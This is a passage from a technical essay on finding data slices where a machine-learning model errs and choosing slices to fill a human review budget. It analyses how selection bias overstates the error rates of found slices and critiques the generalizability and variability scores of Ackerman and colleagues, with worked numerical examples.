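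No fast method is likely to have a strong guarantee. Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian (2023), in *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment*, study how to cover blue items with sets that contain as few red items as possible. If errors are blue and correct predictions are red, their problem is close to the attention-set problem, except that theirs fixes the number of errors to cover and minimises the number of correct predictions included. They cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always keep the number of red items within a constant factor of the minimum. The guarantee for their own algorithm weakens roughly with the cube root of the number of sets.

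### Other ways to fill the budget

Ackerman and colleagues compare greedy set cover with five other strategies, two of which also use slices. Rank order takes slices from the top of a fixed ranking until the next one would exceed the budget. FreaAI's ranking weighs each slice's error rate against its support, using a curve fitted to all the slices found. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes a newer slice finder that also ranks slices, because analysing them all is often impractical. Slices whose errors are consistent and whose members resemble each other rank first.

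A fixed ranking doesn't account for overlap. If the ranking in the example were P, Q, R, S, this strategy would take P and Q, then stop because R doesn't fit. P and Q together contain 55 rows and 15 errors, whereas greedy set cover found 23 errors with the same budget.

The random-order baseline shuffles the slices before adding them. The selected data should still have a higher error rate than the full dataset, because the model underperforms on every slice in the list. Comparing another ordering with this baseline therefore shows how much that ordering contributes beyond the choice of slices.

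The other three strategies don't use slices:

- **Lowest confidence** selects the rows where the model gives its own prediction the lowest probability. With 1,000 rows and a 10% budget, the cutoff is the hundredth-lowest value. If many rows tie at the cutoff, the set has to be smaller, and if all rows tie there is no rule.
- **Worst label** sorts the true labels by error rate and takes all the rows with the worst label, then the next worst, while they fit. In the Avila data this means selecting the copyists whose pages the model most often gets wrong.
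- **Random rows** selects a random share *b* of the data, which on average contains a share *b* of the errors.

The strategies differ in what they need when someone applies them to new data:

| Strategy | Needed for each new row |
|---|---|
| Set cover, rank order, random order | Feature values |
| Lowest confidence | The model's confidence |
| Worst label | The true label |
| Random rows | Nothing |

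Worst label therefore can't help decide which new cases to review, since anyone who has the true label can already see whether the model is wrong. It also often fails to produce a rule. Three of the four datasets that Ackerman and colleagues tested have only two labels, and the worst label always had too many rows for even a 20% budget.

The strongest alternative to slice rules is to select the rows where the model is least confident. This method is simple, can select almost exactly the share of rows the user wants, and needs no labels to set the cutoff. But it requires access to the model, misses errors the model makes with high confidence, and doesn't explain what the selected rows have in common, whereas a slice rule such as "age over 60" gives a developer somewhere to start.

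### What a larger budget buys

The 37-row slice in Ackerman and colleagues' toy dataset of 1,000 rows and 50 errors is their attention set for a budget of 5%. They also give one for 10%:

| | Budget 5% | Budget 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Rows selected | 37 | 99 |
| Errors selected | 13 | 21 |
| Error rate in the set | 35% | 21% |
| Error coverage | 26% | 42% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.299 | 0.282 |
| Error rate in the other rows | 3.8% | 3.2% |
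| Overall error rate if the selected errors are fixed | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The larger budget adds 62 rows and 8 errors. About one in three rows in the smaller set contains an error, compared with about one in eight of the added rows. The added rows are still much better than random ones, since 62 rows picked at random from outside the smaller set would contain only two or three errors.

The harmonic mean combines error rate and error coverage in one number, and is low if either of them is low:

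*H* = 2 × error rate × error coverage / (error rate + error coverage)

For the smaller set this is 2 × 0.351 × 0.26 / 0.611 = 0.299. Writing both measures as counts gives a simpler form:

*H* = 2 × errors selected / (rows selected + all errors)

This gives 26/87 = 0.299 for the smaller set and 42/149 = 0.282 for the larger one. By this measure, it is slightly better to choose the smaller set and leave half the budget unused.

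The simpler form also shows that adding rows raises *H* only if their error rate is more than half the current *H*. Here the threshold is 0.299/2, or about 15%, and the added rows have an error rate of 13%, so *H* falls.

That threshold does not depend on the costs of missed errors and reviews. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a review, any group of rows with an error rate above 10% is worth reviewing, so the larger set is better. If it costs five times as much, the threshold is 20% and the smaller set is better. Someone who knows these costs should use them instead of *H*.

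### The coverage curve

Ackerman and colleagues plot error coverage against the size of the attention set to show how a strategy performs at every budget. The curve moves in steps, because coverage changes only when another slice fits. It starts at the size of the first slice, so if that slice holds 12% of the data, there is no attention set for a budget of 5% or 10%. The curve can't go down, because each set contains the smaller ones. It usually flattens as the strategy runs out of good slices.

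Two lines help in reading the curve. Selecting rows at random gives a diagonal, on which 10% of the data covers 10% of the errors. A perfect strategy, which would select only errors until none were left, gives the upper limit. If the model's overall error rate is *e*, a share *s* of the data can cover at most *s*/*e* of the errors, up to 100%.

In the toy dataset, a perfect set of 37 rows would cover 74% of the errors, compared with 26% for the attention set. With 99 rows, the perfect set would cover all of the errors and the attention set 42%. On the census data, where the error rate is about 15%, even a perfect set with a 10% budget would miss a third of the errors.

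The maximum harmonic mean also depends on the size of the set. It reaches 1 only when the set contains every error and nothing else, which means the set's share of the data equals the model's error rate. A larger set must include correct predictions, so 99 rows in the toy dataset can't score above 100/149 = 0.67. Ackerman and colleagues suggest stopping at the budget where a strategy's *H* is highest. On the census data, though, *H* for the slice strategies tended to peak beyond their 20% limit, so following this advice would mean using the whole budget.

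### Setting the budget from review capacity

The budget often depends on how many cases people can review. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lets a model decide most loan applications and sends the hardest to its staff, choosing the share to send based on how many staff it has. If the bank gets 2,000 applications a day and its staff can review 200, the budget is 10%.

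On large platforms the budget can be far smaller. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. If each reviewer checked 10,000 posts a month, the budget would be one post in 400, or 0.25%.

A manager who can still choose the review capacity needs to know how much adding capacity would improve performance. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) plots the best achievable performance against the share of decisions that people review. In its example, reviewing 20% of decisions allows an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of up to about 0.93.

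Once the capacity is fixed, the natural way to compare two rules is to count the errors reviewers correct with each. *PairAudit* (2026) does this for systems that detect network intrusions. On one dataset, with the same number of reviews, reviewers corrected an average of 225 errors with the baseline rule and 328 with the new one.

### When a rule selects more than its budget

The budget limits the size of the attention set only on the build set. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the same rule may select a larger share of new data.

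Chance alone causes small overruns. If 9.9% of the population meets the larger toy rule's conditions, more than 40% of new 1,000-row samples will contain over 100 matching rows. The smaller rule selects 3.7% against a budget of 5%, and that margin means it would go over budget in only one or two samples out of a hundred.

Pugnana and colleagues found the same pattern in methods that let a model decline to answer. They tested 18 of these methods on 44 datasets, requiring the model to answer a minimum share of cases (its "coverage"). On two-class tasks, the methods met this minimum on test data only 40% to 56% of the time. Most shortfalls were small, though. With one percentage point of leeway, the best method met the minimum 89% of the time, and with five points, two methods always did.

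*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports similarly small misses for a rule that stops a language model partway through its reasoning. The researchers set the cutoff on a random half of the data and applied it to the other half. In every setting, the share of attempts stopped differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

Much larger overruns happen when the new data differs from the data used to set the rule. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) chose a confidence cutoff that set aside 10% of an image classifier's training data. The same cutoff set aside 23.6% of the test images, probably because the model was more confident about images it had trained on. This is another reason to keep the build set separate from the training set.

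Their remedy is to reset the cutoff on held-out data, which needs no labels. With *n* examples, the share set aside will, with probability 1 − *δ*, be within

*ε* = √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*)

of the target. For 95% confidence, 1,000 examples guarantee a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

The same formula applies to a slice rule, since the rows it selects can be counted without knowing which are errors. If the count is too high, the simplest fix is to drop the last slice added. A confidence cutoff allows finer control because it can add or remove a few rows at a time, while dropping a slice may remove many at once.

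An attention set that exceeds its budget can also be a sign that the model is getting worse. Ackerman and colleagues (2021) use the sizes of weak slices to detect changes in the data before any labels arrive. If many weak slices take up a larger share of the data than before, the model is probably making more errors. Cutting the attention set back to its budget would then leave more of those errors unreviewed.

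#### The effect on a review queue

Suppose the bank's rule selects 12% of applications instead of 10%. Staff now receive 240 cases a day, which is 20% more than the 200 they can review, so the backlog grows by 40 cases a day. After 20 working days, 800 cases are waiting, and a new case takes four days to reach a reviewer. If the rule selected 23.6%, as in the image example, the backlog would grow by 272 cases a day.

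The same overrun matters more when the budget is small, since two extra percentage points on a 2% budget would double the work. The budget is a share of applications, but staff capacity is a number of cases, so a rise in applications also uses more of that capacity even if the rule's share doesn't change.

If staff review only 200 of the 240 cases the rule selected, chosen at random, they would miss a sixth of the errors in those cases on average, and error coverage would fall from 42% to 35%. Dropping the slices added last is better, because the rows they add usually have the lowest error rate.

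Even a rule that selects exactly 10% on average would leave the bank with a backlog. The daily number of cases would vary by about 13 either side of 200. Staff can't use spare time on a quiet day to review cases that haven't arrived, so quiet days don't fully make up for busy ones. After 250 working days, the average backlog would be about 160 cases, most of a day's work, and still growing. With a budget of 9%, staff would receive 180 cases on an average day and more than 200 on only about one day in twenty, so backlogs would stay small.

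Lykouris and Weng argue against using a fixed cutoff when arrivals and staffing change. Their method sends a post to reviewers only if the expected harm from relying on the model's decision outweighs the delay that one more case would cause. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so it becomes more selective as the queue grows. In their simulations, the method did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

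## Why a found slice looks worse than it is

The error rates used to choose slices under a budget all come from the build set. They are usually too high because a search returns the slices with the most errors, and some of those slices have so many partly by chance.

### Chance in a single slice

A slice's true error rate is the rate the model would have on an unlimited supply of examples that meet the slice rule. Chung and colleagues take a similar view, treating each slice as a sample of everything the model might ever process. The observed error rate is the true rate plus noise. For a slice with *n* examples and a true error rate of *p*, the standard deviation of the noise is

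√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a slice has 50 examples and a true error rate of 10%, the standard error of its measured error rate is 4.2 percentage points. The slice would contain five errors on average, but three or seven would be unremarkable.

A small slice can have a high error rate by chance. In the German credit data, the model was wrong about 7 of the 21 people with one type of credit history, or 33%, compared with 23% of people overall. Ackerman and colleagues calculated that about 19% of random groups of 21 people would have an error rate at least that high. If the slice had contained 42 people and 14 errors, the same 33%, only about 4% of random groups of that size would have matched it.

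Noise in a slice's measured error rate averages out if the slice was named in advance, but not if it was picked as the worse of two. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Noise doesn't bias the average, but it nearly always creates a gap. So if two slices have the same true error rate, the measured rate of the one that looks worse will be too high, by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the noise in a single slice's rate.

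The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. If all the slices have the same true rate and their noise is independent and roughly normal, the worst of 10 slices looks worse than it is by 1.54 standard deviations on average. The figure is 2.51 for 100 slices, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000.

### A dataset with no weak slices

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% everywhere, and a search compares 1,000 independent slices of the same size. None of them is weak, but the search will still return one as the worst:

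| Support | Standard deviation of noise | Worst slice, normal approximation | Worst slice, binomial | Average on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 24% | 26% | 10% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 17% | 17.5% | 10% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 14% | 14.6% | 10% |

The binomial column is more accurate because it uses the actual distribution of error counts, which is lopsided for small slices. A slice of 50 can have many more than five errors but no fewer than zero.

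Slice Finder's minimum effect size gives only partial protection. A slice with an error rate of 26%, compared with 10% elsewhere, has an effect size of 0.42, just enough to pass a threshold of 0.4. At a support of 200, the effect size would be about 0.22. Slice Finder also applies a significance test, but testing many slices creates false alarms too. Chung and colleagues point out that if each of eight tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

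Selection can also make a useless fix look effective. A developer who saw the slice's 26% error rate might collect more training data for that slice, retrain the model and test it on new examples. The error rate would drop to about 10% even if the extra data had done nothing.

A milder version of the problem arises without any search. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups are biased upwards. The variance of the groups' scores, for example, includes the noise in each score as well as the real differences. If ten groups of 200 people all had a true error rate of 10%, the gap between the best and worst measured rates would average about 6.5 percentage points. The paper warns that developers may give up more accuracy than necessary to remove such disparities.

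### Choosing, tuning and assembling

Choosing the worst of many fixed slices makes that slice look worse than it is. A slice finder may add to this bias by tuning each slice's boundaries to the errors it has seen, and a size budget leads it to assemble slices that cover those same errors.

Even a modest table has many slices to choose from. For the 13 census features that Ackerman and colleagues used in 2023, FreaAI fits 377 trees, one for each combination of up to three features. If each tree had ten leaves, there would be 3,770 slices to compare.

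Each tree also uses the errors to choose its cut points. Suppose the true error rate is 10% at every age, and an analyst fixes the range 40 to 49 in advance. This range contains 50 people and 7 errors, a rate of 14%. A search that can move the limits drops the ten people aged 40 and 41 because the model made no errors on them, and the rate rises to 7/40, or 17.5%. It then adds the five people aged 50, two of whom the model got wrong, and the rate rises to 9/45, or 20%. On new data, the analyst's range and the search's range of 42 to 50 would both have an average error rate of 10%.

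Counting only trees or leaves understates how many slices the search could have returned. A feature with 50 distinct values has 50 × 51/2 = 1,275 possible ranges, and a pair of such features has about 1.6 million combinations of ranges. A tree doesn't check them all, but it makes many comparisons that don't appear in the output before it reaches its final leaves. When FreaAI shrinks an interval on a numeric feature, Ackerman and colleagues allow only a single interval, not a union of several, partly to avoid overfitting.

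A search that can set a slice's limits anywhere can find slices with a 100% error rate by chance. The frog-call data has 2,159 recordings, 41 errors and 22 numeric features. If the features had nothing to do with the errors, sorting the recordings by any one of them would still put an average of 41 × 40/2,159 = 0.76 pairs of errors next to each other, or about 17 pairs over all 22 features. The search could draw a range around each pair and report it as a slice. Two recordings picked at random would both be errors only about once in 2,800 tries, so each of these slices would look remarkable. The smallest slices that Ackerman and colleagues report for this dataset contain only two recordings.

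The same bias inflates the error coverage of an attention set built from the worst slices. If a build set has 5,000 rows with 500 errors scattered at random, and 1,000 random slices of 50 rows each are drawn from it, the ten worst slices would together hold just under 10% of the rows but about 20% of the errors. On new data, the same rule would cover just under 10% of the errors.

Greedy set cover adds a further bias because it ranks a slice only by the rows that are not yet in the attention set. A slice of 200 rows may meet a minimum size, but if 195 of them are already in the set, its rank depends on the other five. With a true error rate of 10%, about one in twelve such groups of five would contain two or more errors, an observed rate of at least 40%. Comparing the result with the random-order baseline helps to isolate this effect.

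### Overlap and rare errors

The figures for 1,000 independent slices overstate the problem when slices share rows, because the shared rows add the same noise to each slice. If two slices of equal size share 94% of their rows, the correlation between their noise is also 0.94. Picking the worse of the two then makes it look only 0.14 standard deviations worse than it is, on average, compared with 0.56 for slices with no rows in common. The slices for husbands and married people in Slice Finder overlap about this much.

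Overlap between slices also reduces the optimism in a long list, but only partly. If every pair among 1,000 slices shared half their rows, the worst slice would overstate its error rate by 2.3 standard deviations instead of 3.24, a reduction of less than a third. The worst of about 55 independent slices would overstate its error rate by the same amount, so the effective number of candidates is about 55. At a support of 50, the worst slice would show an error rate of about 20% instead of 24%, by the normal approximation.

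False findings also tend to come in groups because slices overlap. A few errors that happen to fall close together raise the error rate of every slice that contains them, so a developer may see a dozen related slices and mistake them for a dozen independent pieces of evidence.

The problem is worse when errors are rare, because the noise is smaller in percentage points but larger relative to the true error rate. At a support of 50, the standard deviation of the noise is 42% of a true rate of 10%, and 99% of a true rate of 2%. The worst of 1,000 slices with a true rate of 2% would have an observed error rate of about 11%, more than five times the true rate. With a true rate of 10%, the ratio is 2.6. The normal approximation gives only 8.4% when the true rate is 2%, so using it would underestimate the problem.

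In their work on drift, Ackerman and colleagues ran FreaAI on random halves of the frog-call and census data. Each frog-call half had 20 or 21 errors, and FreaAI found an average of 771 weak slices in it. The census halves had about 1,090 errors each but only 187 weak slices. Some of the 771 slices may describe real weaknesses, but about twenty errors can't provide separate evidence for hundreds of slices.

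### When some slices really are weak

When a model has real weaknesses, as most do, a reported slice's error rate falls toward the average on new data without reaching it. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 slices have a true error rate of 20% and the other 990 have 10%. With 200 examples in each slice, the worst slice is almost certain to be one of the ten. Its observed error rate would average about 24%, and on new data it would fall to 20%, still twice the rate of the other 990.

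With a support of 50, the results are much less reliable. The worst slice would show an error rate of 29% or 30% on average, but about a quarter of the time it would be one of the ordinary slices. Over many such searches, its error rate on new data would average about 18%, because the selected slice usually has a true rate of 20% and otherwise has a true rate of 10%.

A single disappointing result doesn't prove that a slice was a false discovery. If a slice's true rate is 20%, the rate in a sample of 50 new examples will be 14% or less about one time in five. Repantis and colleagues make the same point about a pattern whose lift shrank from 36 points to 5 in their language-model audit.

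Choosing the slice with the worst score hardly exaggerates its weakness when it is so much weaker than the others that it would rank worst in nearly any sample. The exaggeration is greatest when all the slices are equally good, which is also when a developer has the least to gain from the search.

### Selection or a real change

A slice can also stop being weak because the data or the model has changed. Ackerman and colleagues distinguish data drift, a gradual change in the underlying data, from performance drift, a drop in the model's performance. Either can happen over time or when a company starts using the model in another region. Retraining can also remove a weak slice or create a new one, since the errors are specific to one version of the model.

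Selection makes found slices show a lower error rate on the evaluation set than on the build set, even when the two sets are random halves of the same records. The drift experiments also split the errors evenly, so both halves had the same overall error rate. A difference in a slice's error rate between those halves therefore can't come from a general rise or fall in errors.

The two causes also have different effects. Selection tends to make a found slice's error rate move back towards the average on new data, but it has no such effect on slices that someone named before seeing the errors. A real change can move the error rate of either kind of slice in either direction. It may also change a slice's share of the data, which selection on errors is unlikely to do. A stable share doesn't rule out a real change, however, because the relationship between the features and the right answers can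 change while the mix of examples stays the same.

The cleanest way to separate the effect of selection from a later change in the data or the model is to hold back an evaluation set from the same period as the build set, and also collect later data. Suppose a large slice has an error rate of 24% on the build set, 20% on the evaluation set and 12% a year later. The first drop, of 4 points, is probably due to selection, and the second, of 8 points, to a change in the data or the model. Without the evaluation set, you would see only a 12-point drop and couldn't tell how much of the original weakness was real.

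### Does a large minimum size solve the problem?

Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that SliceLine's large minimum support, short list of results and manual inspection, aided by statistical tests, make false discoveries unlikely. The part about minimum support is easy to check for the default of 32 rows or 1% of the data. The table shows the worst of 1,000 independent slices of the minimum size when the true error rate is 15% everywhere:

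| Rows in build set | Minimum support | Standard deviation of noise | Worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 or fewer | 32 | 6.3 points | 38% |
| 7,300 | 73 | 4.2 points | 30% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 2.1 points | 22% |
| 2.46 million | 24,583 | 0.2 points | 15.7% |

The last row matches the size of the largest census dataset in the SliceLine experiments, not counting a replicated copy. On that dataset, Sagadeeva and Boehm evaluated 12,021 slices with two conditions and 27,288 with three. Even if all of these slices were independent and as small as the rules allow, the worst slice would overstate a true rate of 15% by only about one point, so their argument holds for data of this size.

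It is much weaker for many developers' build sets. The second row is for a set about the size of a 15% build set from the smaller census dataset, and at that size an ordinary slice can appear to have twice its true error rate. The minimum stays at 32 for any dataset under 3,200 rows.

A short list doesn't help much either. It limits the number of false findings but not their share, and it consists of the slices whose error rates are likely to be most overstated. If a dataset has no weak slices, every slice in a top-four list is a false finding. Manual inspection is also limited, because someone who opens a slice of 32 rows with 12 errors will see 12 genuine mistakes and can often think of a reason for them, even if the slice is a false finding.

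SliceLine's score is another safeguard, which this argument leaves out. At a weight of 0.95 and an overall error rate of 15%, the score excludes nearly every slice with only 1% of the rows. In a build set of 3,200 rows, SliceLine would therefore not list the 32-row slice with a 38% error rate. In a build set of 800 rows, the same slice would hold 4% of the data and score about 0.26, high enough to be listed. Larger slices can also be listed by chance, but their error rates are less exaggerated.

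The score gives much less protection when the model is accurate. Suppose the build set has 3,200 rows and the true error rate is 1% everywhere. A slice of 32 rows with three errors has a relative error of 9.4 and scores 3.0. About four in every 1,000 slices of that size would have at least three errors, so a search through 1,000 independent such slices would almost certainly find one and score it well above zero.

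## Measuring the gap between build and evaluation data

Selection makes a model's performance on the chosen slices look worse on the build set than it really is, but the size of this effect varies by search method and dataset. Ackerman and colleagues measured the effect in their 2023 comparison of strategies for filling a size budget. They used the coverage curve, which plots error coverage against the size of the attention set, and measured how high it is, how far it drops on the evaluation set, and how much it moves when the build set changes.

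### Area, G and V

Suppose a strategy exactly fills budgets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on both sets, with these results:

| Budget | Build coverage | Evaluation coverage | Difference | Random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 15% | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The height of the curve is the area under it, divided by the largest size it reaches:

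area = Σ *m*ᵢ × (*n*ᵢ₊₁ − *n*ᵢ) / *n*ₘₐₓ

Here *m*ᵢ is the error coverage at the *i*-th budget and *n*ᵢ is the share of the data selected. The result is the average coverage over all sizes from zero to the largest, with coverage counted as zero until the first slice fits. A strategy that finds good slices at small budgets therefore scores higher. In the example, the area is (0.20 + 0.34 + 0.45) × 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 on the build set, 0.17 on the evaluation set and 0.08 for random rows. (The paper calls this measure AUC, but it has nothing to do with the AUC that measures how well a model ranks examples.)

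The drop between the two sets is the generalizability score:

*G* = Σ (build coverage − evaluation coverage)² / Σ (build coverage)²

Both sums run over all the budgets. For the example,

*G* = (0.0064 + 0.0144 + 0.0169 + 0.0169) / (0.0400 + 0.1156 + 0.2025 + 0.2916) = 0.0546/0.6497 = 0.084

A higher score means worse generalization, despite the score's name. Zero means that coverage was the same on both sets at every budget. The score is a ratio of squares, so its square root is easier to interpret. The square root of 0.084 is 0.29, so the typical gap is 29% of the build coverage.

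Even that understates the loss, since random rows would cover some errors too. The strategy's lead over random rows averages 26 points on the build set and 14 on the evaluation set. Here, a *G* of only 0.084 corresponds to losing nearly half of that lead.

The variability score, *V*, measures how much coverage varies across several build sets drawn from the same source, with lower values meaning steadier coverage. At each budget, Ackerman and colleagues take the variance of the build sets' coverage values at exactly that size. They divide it by √*q*, where *q* is the number of curves that extend to that size, and average the results over all budgets. If coverage at a 10% budget has a standard deviation of 4 points across ten build sets, that budget contributes 0.0016/√10, or about 0.0005.

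### Four datasets, ten splits

Ackerman and colleagues tested their six strategies on four public datasets. Adult is the census data, and the credit data records whether customers of a Taiwanese bank defaulted on a card payment. The Avila task is to identify a page's copyist. The electrical grid task is to predict whether a simulated grid is stable.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Error rate | Rows in a build set | Errors in a build set |
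|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 13 | 15% | 7,330 | 1,100 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 23 | 19% | 4,500 | 860 |
| Avila | 21,867 | 10 | 3% | 3,280 | 100 |
| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 12 | 12% | 1,500 | 180 |

The last two columns follow from the others, since each build set held 15% of the records.

They repeated the same procedure ten times for each dataset:

1. Divide the records at random into 70% for training, 15% for the build set and 15% for the evaluation set.
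2. Train a new random forest on the training set.
3. Run FreaAI on the build set to find slices.
4. Let each strategy choose an attention rule for a series of budgets up to 20%.
5. Apply the same rules to the evaluation set and count the errors they select.

On the build sets, greedy set cover and rank order had the largest areas on every dataset except Avila, but on the evaluation sets their areas were much closer to those of the other strategies. In the Adult curves, too, both slice strategies are well above the rest on the build data, and the gap is smaller on the evaluation data. Ackerman and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting. The paper presents these results as charts, which show the ranking of the strategies more reliably than the exact drop in area.

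The slice strategies also had poor *G* scores, contrary to the paper's argument that feature-based rules should generalize better than others because they capture a real relationship between the features and the errors. Such a relationship may well exist, but a search with a thousand errors or fewer also picks up chance patterns.

The confidence strategy's cutoff doesn't depend on which build rows are errors, so it can't overfit to them. Its coverage can differ between the build and evaluation data by chance, but it doesn't tend to be lower on the evaluation data.

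The random-order strategy adds FreaAI's slices in an order that doesn't depend on the errors, yet Ackerman and colleagues include it among the strategies that generalize poorly. At least part of the gap must therefore come from the search for slices, before any are selected.

The slice strategies matched or beat the baselines on *V*, and compared especially well with the confidence strategy. Random rows also had a good *V*.

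#### Why Avila is different

On Avila, the confidence and random-order strategies did better than set cover and rank order. Besides the shortage of errors, Ackerman and colleagues point out that the dataset's creators put a lot of work into its features, so the model is accurate and its confidence predicts its mistakes well.

Having so few errors makes measured coverage noisy. If a fixed rule truly covers 40% of errors, its measured coverage has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 errors and 1.5 points with 1,100. On Avila, build and evaluation coverage would therefore typically differ by about 7 points by chance alone. An ordering meant to put the best slices first would then mostly reflect noise, so it isn't surprising that a random order did at least as well.

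### The combined ranking rewards overfitting

Ackerman and colleagues combine the measures with TOPSIS, a standard method for ranking options on several criteria. TOPSIS builds an ideal option from the best value found on each criterion, and a worst option from the worst values. An option's score is its distance from the worst option, divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and ideal options. Ackerman and colleagues give the area a weight of 0.6, and *G* and *V* weights of 0.2 each.

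This ranking uses the area from the build set, which overfitting inflates. Suppose strategy A has an area of 0.25 on the build set and 0.11 on the evaluation set. Strategy B has 0.12 on both, with identical coverage at every budget, so its *G* is zero. Suppose also that their *V* scores are equal. The standard version of TOPSIS divides each criterion by the root of its sum of squares before applying the weights. A then leads by 0.28 on area and B leads by 0.20 on *G*, so A ranks first with a score of 0.28/0.48 = 0.58 to B's 0.42, even though A finds fewer errors on new data.

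The slice strategies had the best combined scores on every dataset except Avila, and the paper names set cover as the most successful strategy overall. Given the weights in the combined score, this is weak evidence that set cover is the best choice for new cases. The area on the evaluation set would be a more direct test, because it already reflects any loss from overfitting and doesn't need a separate penalty.

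TOPSIS scores may not be comparable across datasets, although Ackerman and colleagues also suggest comparing them because they always lie between 0 and 1. Each score depends on which other strategies are in the comparison, and the worst-label strategy produced a rule only on Avila, so a score of 0.7 there may not mean the same thing as 0.7 on Adult.

### What *G* leaves out

*G* doesn't show whether coverage rose or fell, because squaring the differences removes their sign. In the first example, *G* would still be 0.084 if evaluation coverage had been 0.28, 0.46, 0.58 and 0.67, which is higher than build coverage at every budget. A simple alternative is the relative drop in total coverage. For the original numbers, this is 1 − 1.07/1.53, or 30%, and it would be negative if coverage rose.

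Squaring also means that chance differences never cancel out, even when averaged over many splits. Random rows can't overfit, but with budgets from 1% to 20% in steps of one point, their expected *G* is about 0.01 on Adult, 0.06 on the grid data and 0.12 on Avila, where errors are scarcest. A fixed rule with the build coverages in the example would have a lower *G* because its coverage is higher, but it would still score about 0.03 on Avila and 0.003 on Adult. A *G* of 0.05 would therefore be clear evidence of overfitting on Adult, but much weaker evidence on Avila.

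A single score can also hide how the loss depends on the budget. In the example, the strategy loses 40% of its coverage at a budget of 5%, but only 24% at a budget of 20%. The larger budgets dominate both sums because their coverage is higher. A team that can review only 5% of cases should look at the gap at that budget.

Finally, *G* compares coverage but does not account for how many rows the rule selected. If a rule selects 10% of the build set and 15% of the evaluation set, and covers 40% of the errors in both, its *G* is zero. Yet the error rate in the attention set has fallen from 4 times the average to 2.7 times, and reviewers have 50% more cases to check. Reports of *G* should therefore include the size of the attention set on both datasets.

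### Gaps in recent studies

Recent papers seldom report *G*, but several report how their slices performed on data held out from the search. In the language-model audit by Repantis and colleagues, even the weakness the researchers built into the test lost 28% of its lift on held-out data.

*SubROC* reports much worse results for a search that doesn't control for slice size. It divided each dataset into four equal parts, trained a model on one, searched another for slices where the model's AUC was unusually low, and tested those slices on a third. Each slice had to contain at least 20 rows. On five datasets, only one of the 25 top slices passed the significance test.

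On Adult, the top five slices averaged 27 people each, and their AUC was 0.92 below the overall figure, so it must have been close to zero. But only about 4% of their members were in the negative class, or roughly one person per slice. With a single negative, AUC depends entirely on where the model ranks that person. The search had found small groups in which one negative had an unusually high score.

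When the search favoured slices that were large, had balanced classes, and were weaker than the broader slices containing them, 77 of the 100 slices it found on Adult passed the test. The top five now averaged about 6,500 people, more than half of the search data, and their AUC was only 0.06 below the overall figure. The improvement varied a lot between datasets. On bank marketing data, 22 of 100 slices passed, and on a credit approval dataset with only 690 records, none of 41 did. A slice of 25 people can fail such a test even when the model does underperform on it, so the 24 failures in the simpler search may not all be false findings.

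The same problem appears when searching for groups with unusual outcomes instead of model errors. Yang and colleagues searched two thirds of each dataset for such groups and scored them on the remaining third using KL divergence, a measure of how far a group's outcomes differ from the overall distribution. The true value can't be negative, but an estimate from new data can, and a negative estimate gives no support for the claim that the group is unusual. With a minimum group size of 50, seven of the 76 results for the four competing methods were negative, while Yang and colleagues' own method, AtomSD, had no negative results.

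A study of heart-attack patients is more encouraging. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, use a decision tree to find groups for which a model's predicted risk of death is too high or too low. They used 20% of the records of 30,510 clinical trial patients to train six risk models, 60% to find the groups and 20% to check them. Estimates for the same groups were highly correlated between the search and checking data. They recommend ignoring groups of fewer than 50 patients.

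When the correlation is high, the groups have kept roughly the same order, but the estimates may still have changed in size. If the model underestimated risk by 30%, 20% and 10% in three groups on the build data, and by 15%, 10% and 5% on new data, the correlation would be exactly 1 even though every gap had halved. Neher and Wolfson treat the estimates from the search data as exploratory.

### What *V* leaves out

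Random rows have a good *V* because they cover close to 10% of the errors every time they select 10% of the data. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of stability is useless. A better rule can also have a worse *V*, because coverage naturally varies more as it gets closer to 50%, even if the rule never changes. On an Adult build set, the coverage of a fixed rule that captures 40% of the errors has about three times the variance of the coverage of a random 10% of rows.

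The score also depends on the experiment's design. Dividing by √*q* means that forty build sets would give half the *V* that ten would, even if coverage varied just as much. If a strategy finds no rule for a small budget on some build sets, the calculation leaves those sets out at that budget instead of counting them as a sign of instability.

Each of the ten splits also had its own random forest, which made its own mistakes, so a change in coverage from one split to the next could come from the new build set or the new model. A developer with one finished model only needs to know how much the choice of build set matters, and could measure this by training the model once and repeatedly drawing build sets from the remaining 30% of the data. Two such sets, each 15% of the data, would share about half their rows, so coverage would look somewhat more stable than it is.

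Holding too much fixed can make a method look more stable than it is. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test questions by which of 18 language models fail them. Over 50 random resamples of 1,253 questions, the groupings had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.99, where 1 means identical groups and 0 is the level expected by chance. The resampling kept each question's numerical representation fixed, including the models' results. A separate run of the pipeline produced 23 groups instead of 25, which Saban attributes to random variation in the clustering step. The 0.99 therefore measures how stable the groups are when the questions change, and is little evidence of how stable they would be with different models.

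### Steady coverage can hide changing rules

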